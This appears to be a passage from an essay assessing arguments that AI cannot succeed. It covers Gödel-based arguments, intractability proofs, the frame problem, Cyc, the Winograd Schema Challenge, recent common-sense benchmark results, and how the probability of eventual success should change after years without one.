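Papert was not much impressed by the new networks either. He counted the 558 passes as 2,232 repetitions, one for each example shown, and asked which tasks such a machine would learn even more slowly. This was a fair question in 1988, because success with eight inputs is weak evidence of success with a million. But it was a question about how much training a task would need, and the theorems about one-layer perceptrons could not answer it. Researchers had to build larger networks to find out, and descendants of the 1985 procedure now train language models.

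### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas aimed much higher. Minsky and Papert had studied one kind of network, but Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine of any kind could be an adequate model of the human mind. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Every machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, which is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them.
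2. Every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove.
3. A human being can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

The Gödel sentence amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in this system." If the system could prove it, the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. Programmers can add the sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas described the dispute as a game in which the defender of machines first specifies a machine, and Lucas then finds the sentence it cannot prove.

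Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a suitable machine can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if the system is a complete description of the person's own reasoning, the person cannot prove that it is consistent either. Lucas replied that this limit need not apply to a mind that is not a machine. That is true, but his argument was meant to settle whether minds are machines, so it cannot assume that they are not.

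The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, and that people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. In standard logic an inconsistent system can prove any statement, but people aren't willing to assert just any statement. This is a good reason to think that people are roughly consistent most of the time, though it doesn't prove that all their mathematical beliefs are consistent. A machine could also conclude from the same sort of evidence that it is roughly consistent, without deriving this as a theorem.

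The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports another objection, by Paul Benacerraf, who pointed out in 1967 that one has to understand a system well to construct its Gödel sentence. The system that describes a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand, so people could be machines without ever being able to find their own Gödel sentence. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help find it. C. H. Whiteley had replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. If he can't consistently assert it, the sentence is true and everyone else can say so, but that is a poor reason to conclude that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

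The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a new form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the new version as an attempt to derive a contradiction from the idea that a mathematician is a machine. Suppose that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads her to a falsehood. So she can conclude that F is sound, and that so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But on the original assumption her reasoning is just that of F′, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning.

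This version still depends on her knowing that she is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers thought this was its weakest point and tried to show that claiming to know one's own soundness is contradictory in itself, whether or not one is a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott looked at how mathematicians actually behave. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which competent mathematicians accepted until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that it did not work. The theorem itself eventually turned out to be true. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. McDermott found this too vague, and it is hard to see how a mathematician could tell in advance which of her certainties are unassailable.

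In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. He may well have preferred the first option, as Lucas later argued, but his theorem does not prove either one.

Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would predict very little about AI research. Lucas allowed that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines could outdo people in nearly all respects. He called the question that the machine cannot answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He also accepted Alan Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complicated machine might behave quite unlike the simple ones of the day. Such a machine might even begin to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly, but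 Lucas said it would then no longer count as a machine. A funder would be mistaken to reject a project on these grounds, because Lucas accepted that the project might succeed and denied only that the result should be called a machine.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

A more recent argument about machines that learn from examples concerns time and resources instead of what is possible in principle. In December 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if no algorithm can solve every case of it in practical time as the cases get larger. Such proofs usually assume a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

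They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*, and each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that does better than guessing. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that are appropriate in situation *s*, she needs

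Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess is appropriate, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink, though not too fast, as the situations get larger. The method doesn't have to succeed every time. This is a very weak requirement for "human-like", which makes the result look strong. If Dr. Ingenia can't meet it, real engineers with messy data and limited budgets should do worse.

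The proof shows that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve another problem, which theorists already had good reason to think intractable. In that problem, someone gets sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether a short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Someone with a fast learning method could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it doesn't, there probably isn't one. So if this second problem has no fast solution, neither does Dr. Ingenia's.

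Guerzhoy (2024) traced the gap to what *D* stands for, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence). *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The argument works only if the learning method succeeds on all of these distributions, including many unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on the others would not solve the coin-tossing problem, so the proof does not rule it out.

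The same reasoning would also show that problems already solved are intractable. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks have been able to learn to classify since 2012. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics, and so "prove" that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. The same substitution would work for the trivial task of telling whether an image is darker or lighter than a fixed level of grey. The theorem about arbitrary distributions can still be correct, but it shows only that some distributions are too hard to learn.

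This is a worst-case result, and worst cases can be unlike the cases that matter. Guerzhoy compares it with satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to each of a set of variables so that they meet a list of constraints. As far as anyone knows, no fast method solves every such problem, but there is a fast method if each constraint involves only two variables. A particular satisfiability problem is therefore not necessarily hard just because it belongs to a family with hard members.

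Human behaviour has structure that a learner could exploit. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images they respond to have regularities that networks designed for images exploit. Assumptions built into a learner, which researchers call inductive biases, make some patterns easier to learn at the expense of others. The online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) summarised a presentation of the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues, with the qualification that learning is this hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning system makes additional assumptions, and the open question is whether anyone can find good enough ones.

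A defender of the proof could reply that human behaviour includes the worst cases, because people can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input in ways that nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and if the data include the intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Learning to predict the messages someone encrypts with a secret, random key is also impossible, but no one would call a machine unintelligent for failing at that. The defender would have to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour that a human-like machine needs.

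Guerzhoy has shown that the proof doesn't settle whether human behaviour is learnable. He doesn't claim that it is, and says that it may be too hard to learn in practice. The low standard that Dr. Ingenia had to meet doesn't settle the question either. Van Rooij and colleagues made her problem easier in some respects, but they also required a method that works for every distribution, which may have made it much harder.

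A child could not learn an arbitrary distribution from examples any better than a computer could, unless brains have some unknown way round the limits on computation. Yet children do learn to behave like people, so either their problem is much easier than the worst case or they start with a great deal of useful structure. In 1969 Minsky and Papert asked whether people were a counterexample to their claim that fast learning needs prior structure. They thought not, because brains and cultures supply so much of it. Children's success shows that the hardness of learning arbitrary distributions does not automatically carry over to human behaviour. But children inherit a brain shaped by evolution, which they don't get by sampling other people's behaviour, and an engineer might have to supply something comparable.

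Van Rooij had also helped apply this kind of reasoning to scientists. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) considered researchers trying to infer the mental processes behind people's behaviour. This task remains hard even with perfect observations and complete data, according to the summary in Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025). Cognitive scientists have not concluded that they should give up, and van Rooij and colleagues recommend that they use computational models as tools. If cognitive science can make progress despite worst-case hardness, AI research can too.

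### A checklist for impossibility claims

Anyone who meets a new proof that AI cannot do something can ask five questions about it:

- Which class of systems does the proof cover? A proof about one design does not apply to a machine with more layers, more memory or access to other programs unless someone shows that it does. The class should also stay fixed, so that a machine which succeeds counts as a counterexample.
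- Which task does it rule out, and does the goal require that task? A machine could run a hospital without ever proving its own Gödel sentence.
- Does it rule out only exact success, or approximate success too? Theorists have proved that perfect play in chess becomes intractable as the board grows, but programs beat every human on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. In the same way, a proof that language models must make some factual errors leaves open how many.
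- Is the result about the worst case or the typical case? A worst-case result predicts failure in practice only if the cases that matter are among the hard ones, and that takes separate evidence.
- Do humans escape the proof? If they don't, it cannot show that machines will fall short of people. In a later retrospect, Lucas (1996), in *Minds, Machines, and Gödel*, gave this as a reason for using Gödel's theorem instead of a related one by Turing, which suggests that there is something no computer can do but not that a human mind can do it.

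## Checking whether the problem is still unsolved: common-sense reasoning

Nobody has proved that a machine cannot have common sense, so a prediction of failure based on the common-sense problem depends on the problem still being unsolved. This is hard to check because the problem has changed. McCarthy wanted to express everyday facts in logic. Later researchers wanted programs to pass tests of everyday understanding, and language models now do well on most of the older tests without using anything like McCarthy's logic.

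### What McCarthy proposed

McCarthy presented his research programme at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), he said that a program has common sense if it automatically draws a sufficiently wide range of immediate conclusions from what it already knows and whatever people tell it. He planned a program called the advice taker, which people could improve just by making statements to it.

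McCarthy's example of a trip to the airport needed sixteen premises, including that the car is at home, that home is in the county and that one can drive within the county. A simple routine would deduce the plan from these. McCarthy expected the intelligence to lie instead in the procedures that selected the premises, because a program that reasoned from everything it knew would take too long. He admitted that he could not fully say how the program would select them.

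The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. One of his complaints was about the word "at". The program had a premise that let it conclude that McCarthy was at home because he was at his desk and the desk was at home. But if "at" includes being right next to something, the program can use the same premise to conclude, one neighbour at a time, that everything is next to everything else. People avoid this mistake, usually without noticing it, which is a large part of why common sense is so hard to write down.

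### The frame problem

The premises of 1958 treat "the car is at home" as simply true, but it stops being true when somebody drives away. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, which used a notation in which every changeable fact names the situation it holds in. Write *s*₀ for the situation at the start and result(*a*, *s*) for the situation after someone does action *a* in situation *s*. A small version of the airport problem then begins like this:

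- At(me, desk, *s*₀)
- At(car, home, *s*₀)
- At(me, car, result(walk, *s*))

The last line gives the effect of walking to the car. Before it can plan the drive, the program also has to know that the car is still at home after the walk, and this doesn't follow from the three lines. As far as logic is concerned, the car might vanish whenever somebody walks towards it. The programmer has to add a statement that walking leaves the car where it was:

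At(car, *x*, *s*) → At(car, *x*, result(walk, *s*))

The program needs similar statements about the fuel in the tank and the keys in the driver's pocket, and then needs them all again for every other action. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might require *m* × *n* statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about facts that an action doesn't change. The frame problem is how to express what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

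An obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays as it is unless a rule implies that it changes. McCarthy developed circumscription, a form of non-monotonic reasoning, for such assumptions. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) explained that a program can assume that the only things that fly are those it has some reason to think fly, so nobody has to tell it that camels don't. In the same way, a program can assume that the only changes are those its rules imply.

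In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the simple version of this remedy fails. Suppose someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies. But the rules also allow a sequence of events in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and Fred survives. That sequence contains no more changes than the sensible one, so a program that only minimizes changes cannot choose between them.

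Raymond Reiter published a tidier solution in 1991. For each changeable fact, the programmer writes one statement that covers every action. For example, the car is at *x* after an action if the action was driving it to *x*, or if it was already at *x* and the action was not driving it somewhere else. The example above then needs roughly 1,000 statements instead of 100,000. The programmer has to think of every way the car can move, including being towed, but the solution does what McCarthy and Hayes needed. By 1997, Murray Shanahan could reasonably call a book *Solving the Frame Problem*.

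So a critic who says that the frame problem is unsolved is wrong about the problem McCarthy and Hayes described. Philosophers usually mean a wider problem, which is how a thinker can consider what is relevant without first going through everything that isn't. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes too. The robot had the bomb's location in its memory but had not inferred that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its plans, but the bomb explodes while this robot is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room because it is busy marking thousands of them, one by one, as things to ignore.

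Jerry Fodor added in 1987 that "most things stay the same" is a useful rule only if you already know which things to keep track of. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so switching it on changes every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Reiter's method doesn't solve this, because a person has already chosen the facts before it starts. Hayes complained that Fodor was talking about a different problem, and Hayes was right about the history. But the wider problem of choosing which facts matter was already there in 1958, when McCarthy could not say how the advice taker would pick out its sixteen premises.

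### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to overcome these difficulties with a very large number of facts. He started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas. His staff would enter the facts by hand, and he expected Cyc to have enough of them after about ten years to learn the rest mainly by reading, with people answering its questions. Dreyfus dismissed the project in 1992.

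The staff had to solve some of the philosophers' problems in practice. Everyday knowledge contains many statements that contradict each other out of context, such as "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire", so the staff divided the facts into thousands of "microtheories", each internally consistent. General-purpose deduction was far too slow, so they added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

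In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cyc had some commercial uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to find patients who met the criteria for medical studies. But it never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading, although the work went on for about 40 years instead of the planned ten. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models.

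This is fairly strong evidence against Lenat's particular claim, because he predicted a point at which the system would take off, and the project went far beyond the planned effort without reaching it. It doesn't prove that the method could never work, since someone could always argue that the system needed more assertions, perhaps 60 million.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Cyc's builders published little that would let an outsider compare its common sense with another system's. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test that any system could take, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He published an expanded version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Davis and Morgenstern also co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), which recounts the test's history.

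The test takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know that large things don't fit in small containers. The program sees only one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and chooses between the two nouns. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 percent on average. The test is also meant to exclude pairs that word association could settle. It would exclude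 "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "fast" and "racecar" often occur together.

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. Six programs entered the only competition, which was held in 2016. It began with 60 pronoun problems that were meant to be about as hard as the schemas but had no twin sentences. The best program got 58 percent. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

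Three years later, programs were scoring almost as well as people on the test. In May 2019 Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent with a language model they had trained further on pronoun problems. By November another group had reached 90.1 percent. People had scored 92.1 percent on about half of the same problems. In 2020 GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, got 88.3 percent without any special training for the task.

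Arpit Sharma's 2019 reasoning program, which took the older approach, solved 84.2 percent of the schemas when a person translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background facts. When software did the translating, it solved fewer than half. The main obstacle was getting from ordinary sentences to the right premises, rather than deducing the answer, and this is again the question McCarthy had left open.

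### What was wrong with the test

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, warned Davis by e-mail that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence, but not to understanding. Eduard Hovy, a specialist in language processing, said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it. Kocijan and colleagues now agree with these critics.

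Researchers also found faults in the sentences. In 37 of the 273, or 13.6 percent, word association gives the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. The sentences had also been on the web for years, and *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large collection of training text contains 58.2 percent of them. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried to correct for faults in the sentences, the training and the scoring, the models they tested performed significantly worse.

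WinoGrande, released in 2019, was an attempt to repair the test. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and a program then removed those that simple statistical classifiers could solve. The best model at first scored 79.1 percent, against 94 percent for people, but by 2021 one had reached 91.3 percent. The filter also created new problems, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 percent of the filtered questions had no twin, so a model that answered by a fixed habit was no longer guaranteed to score only 50 percent. Some questions were also badly written. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", and the choice is between the tables and the tablecloths.

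Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's sentences so that the missing word came at the end. Every model they tested did worse overall. Llama 2 70B, for instance, fell from 78 to 70 percent. They found that memorization had little effect. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because they scored the original sentences by the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank, and the rewritten ones by the probability it assigned to the answer itself. The models were also old by the standards of 2025.

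Other tests have had similar problems. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes research in which models often picked the same answer even after the researchers replaced the scene with irrelevant text. Those researchers removed the faulty questions and called the remaining set GoldenSwag.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined whether repairing common-sense tests makes them a better guide to what a model can do. It compared four tests with their repaired versions, using 23 openly available models. Apart from the rewritten WinoGrande, the repaired tests ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and they were no better at predicting performance on eight other tasks that also require common sense. After allowing for a model's size and general ability,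 common-sense scores clearly helped to predict performance on only a few of these tasks, such as keeping track of a character's false belief or spotting what is physically impossible in a short story. They were of little use for sarcasm. These results suggest that a buyer can't rely on one common-sense score to predict how a model will handle everyday situations in general, although none of the models tested was near the frontier.

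### Results from 2025 and 2026

Test makers responded by looking for questions that people find easy and models find hard. The best known of these tests, SimpleBench, has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the score is the average of five runs. In 2024 the SimpleBench website said that people could get more than 90 percent and the leading models less than 50. The nine people the team tested averaged 83.7 percent.

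| When | Who | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.6% |
| | Nine people | 83.7% |

The project's own article is still titled *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, but this was out of date by September. The leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) also has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro above the human average, at 86.5 percent. A lead of three points could be due to chance, though, because the nine people gave only 225 answers in all (25 each), few enough for chance to shift their average by about five points either way. The results suggest that the best models do about as well on these questions as nine people with a high-school education did.

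In early 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 models said "walk" on the first attempt, usually because the distance was so short. In ten further attempts, only five models were right every time and 33 were never right. One model that answered correctly on the first attempt argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive.

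Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose driving. Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 gave inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas a person who sees why the car must be there will presumably say "drive" every time. The 71.5 percent may therefore consist mostly of people who are completely reliable on this question. Still, more than a quarter of the people got it wrong, which test makers tend to forget. Tang (2026), for example, says in *BrainBench* that every human immediately recognizes the answer to a nearly identical question about returning a rental car.

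BrainBench has 100 such questions. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or phone the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, answered correctly in 80.3 percent of attempts and got 74 percent of the questions right in all ten attempts. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7 percent and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 70.7, so the older model's weakness was not a permanent feature of language models. Tang had no formal human baseline, and after the car wash result we can't assume that people would get nearly everything right.

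The lowest scores come from SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as a plan for lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The requests include many numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in July. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time, and eight of the 12 managed less than 30 percent. But the researchers kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, so, as they acknowledge, the scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

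In a follow-up, they removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, which the models could often state. Some models had recognized the trap but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did so in 86.2 percent of the cases in which it had recognized the trap. A short instruction in the prompt prevented many of the failures. Dennett's first robot similarly had the fact about the bomb in its memory but didn't use it. By McCarthy's definition, this is a lack of common sense, because a program has to draw the obvious conclusion automatically, but it is a much smaller lack than that of MYCIN, which had no concept of death.

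Newer models have since replaced most of those that failed. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the car wash question correctly in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, though by then the question was famous and may have been in its training text. A different gap remained in October, when *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reported that models trained to reason at length were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but did much worse where the two differ. McCarthy had turned to non-monotonic reasoning because of a similar mismatch between ordinary logic and the way people reason.

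### Has AI achieved common sense?

Schuering and Schmid's 2024 conference paper *What Can Computers Do Now?* notes that common sense has no official definition, which makes it extremely difficult to argue about whether anyone has achieved it. People who disagree are often using different standards.

People who say the problem is solved for practical purposes can point to things computers can now do that it used to prevent. Computers can now follow conversations that include sentences like Dreyfus's about the book in the pen and Lenat's about the dog in the window. Kocijan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that almost all successful applications of AI avoided the need for common sense. That is no longer true, since people now make requests of language models in ordinary words and leave most of the background unsaid. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as handling demanding professional work on a computer,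 and a system with no grasp of everyday situations could not do much of that work.

Others accept all this but say that models still lack reliability, and the results on repeated questions support them. A model that gives the right answer seven times out of ten is useful to someone who reads the answer before acting on it, but dangerous in a machine that acts by itself. Kocijan and colleagues gave self-driving cars as an example where performance has to be nearly perfect. But a model's reliability has to be compared with that of people, who also make mistakes. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that the original comparison overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

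Davis and Marcus go further and deny that success on these tests showed common sense. In their paper with Kocijan, they say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must solve a task the way people do. They had thought that working out what "it" refers to required knowledge about trophies and suitcases, but a model trained on half a trillion words found some other way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long made a related point about tests made for people. A person who passes one usually has a range of other abilities, but we can't assume that a machine does.

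This is a good objection to inferring common sense from a score of 90 percent on Winograd schemas. It becomes less convincing as models succeed at very different kinds of tasks, because a trick that works for pronouns won't also work for planning a journey and replying tactfully to a complaint. The same objection applies to failures, since a model can answer wrongly for reasons other than a lack of common sense, as when SaliTrap's numbers keep it from using a fact it can state. Critics who dismiss every success as an artifact but accept every failure as evidence that models lack common sense are not testing whether models have it.

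The evidence no longer supports the claim that AI cannot do common-sense reasoning, which was a fair summary as late as 2016. AI systems are still unreliable at it, especially on questions that suggest a wrong answer, but this problem has been shrinking quickly. It might be a reason to keep a person in charge of a particular machine, but it is a poor reason to predict that the whole programme will fail.

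### Problems that go away without an answer

Language models acquired much of the ability to reason with common sense without the theory that McCarthy was looking for. Nobody gave them a statement that cars stay put while people walk towards them. Reiter solved the narrow frame problem, but his solution played no part in their success. The wider problem is working out what is relevant, which trained networks usually do, though no one can yet explain in detail how.

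A new method can thus dissolve a problem by letting researchers reach their goal without answering the question that seemed to stand in the way. To tell whether this has happened, we have to know what people needed the answer for. McCarthy wanted a theory of common sense because he saw no other way to build a machine that people could instruct in plain statements. People now instruct language models that way, so the missing theory no longer matters for that purpose. The short instruction that helped with SaliTrap is an example of the kind of advice his advice taker was meant to use.

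Formalizing common sense still matters to anyone who wants the theory itself, or who wants a machine whose every conclusion they can trace to a premise that somebody wrote and checked, as a hospital reasonably might. So the statement that nobody has solved this problem can be true in 2026 and useful to a logician, but it is almost no help in predicting what neural networks will be able to do.

### Changing the test

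Defenders of AI complain that once a computer can do something, critics say it never needed intelligence. This is known as the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler is supposed to have said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. The Winograd schemas can look like another, since their creators presented them as a serious test of understanding and lost faith in them after machines passed.

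In this case the complaint is mostly unfair. Hofstadter made his objection in 2011, eight years before any program did well, so it wasn't an excuse made after the fact. The faulty sentences are faulty whoever takes the test, and this can be shown without citing a machine's score, so replacing them was a correction. The argument against the test would have been circular if it had been only that a computer had passed and computers have no common sense.

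A new test is harder to defend when its designers pick the questions because current models fail them. Engineers need such tests to find weaknesses, but the selection guarantees low scores, and somebody can always build another set after the models improve. A low score on such a test is evidence of a general weakness only if the questions resemble what people actually ask and ordinary people do much better under the same conditions. A critic should also say beforehand what score would count as success. ARC-AGI, a series of tests built on unfamiliar puzzles, is now in its third version, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9 percent on that one. It was reasonable to make each version harder, but a critic could not fairly treat a fourth version that no model had passed as proof that the first three results meant nothing.

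Defenders can also lower the standard for solving the problem. Schuering and Schmid suggest that a virtual assistant uses common sense when someone asks it to book a flight and it offers flights, schedules and prices. That standard is too low, because a good travel website met it in 2005. Beating nine people by three points is also weak evidence that models have overtaken humanity.

In 2022, before the latest models existed, Kocijan and colleagues proposed more demanding tests, in which a system reads a long document and gives free-form answers to free-form questions, or carries out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day. Someone who agreed in 2022 that these were the right tests should now be much less confident that common sense is missing, or be able to name instructions that the models still can't follow.

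## How much years without a solution should lower expectations

From McCarthy's proposal in 1958 until about 2019, no program had anything like ordinary common sense. Each year without a solution made failure a little more likely, as critics could point out, but often by less than people suppose. How much less depends on how soon one originally expected a solution.

### A letter in a desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out the probabilities for a simple search. Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. The searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk at all, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

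The easiest way to get the answer is to treat the 20 percent chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that won't open. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After the searcher finds four drawers empty, six remain, and four of them can be opened. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 8/10 to 4/6, or 0.67, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/6. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 1/3.

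Falk and colleagues call these two chances hope functions and derive them from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *L*₀ is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk and *n* is the number of drawers, then after *i* empty drawers:

- Chance that it is in the desk: *L*₀(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *L*₀*i*)
- Chance that it is in the next drawer: *L*₀ / (*n* − *L*₀*i*)

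So a searcher can reasonably lose confidence in the whole search while becoming more hopeful about the next step. Continuing can make sense even as overall confidence falls. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who decides in each period which of several projects to invest in, when at most one can lead to success. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so. Continued effort is therefore poor evidence that researchers are close to a solution.

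People find the desk problem hard. Of 61 students, 35 saw that the chance for the whole desk falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next drawer rises, but only 12 saw both, and nobody got the numbers right. Some students kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others subtracted ten percentage points for each empty drawer, which leaves 10 percent after seven drawers, when the right answer is 33 percent. People make similar mistakes when they argue about AI. Some defenders treat decades of failure as irrelevant, and some critics lower their estimate of success by a fixed amount for every disappointing year.

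### Fifty empty years

Suppose each of 100 research programmes has a 0.8 chance of being able to succeed, and those that can are equally likely to do so in any of the next 100 years. On average, 80 will eventually succeed and 20 never will. After 50 years, 40 will have succeeded and 60 will still be trying, of which 40 will eventually succeed. For each remaining programme, the chance of eventual success has fallen from 0.8 to 40/60, or about 0.67. But eight of the 60 will succeed in the next ten years, so the chance of success in the coming decade has risen from 0.08 to about 0.13.

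The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of eventual success now = odds at the start × chance that a solvable problem would still be open

In this example, the odds that the problem was solvable started at 4 to 1. Half of all solvable problems would still be open by now, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. The same formula works for any assumption about timing. A critic who uses it needs to show that a programme capable of success would probably have succeeded by now.

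Short-term hope rises because the calculation assumes a known limit on the search. That assumption fits a desk known to have eight drawers better than it fits research, where nobody knows how many years of work a problem needs. Spreading the solution date evenly over exactly 100 years implies that a solvable problem will be solved within that time. Its hazard rate, the chance that someone solves it in a given year if nobody has solved it before, therefore climbs from 1 percent in the first year to 2 percent in the fifty-first and 100 percent in the last.

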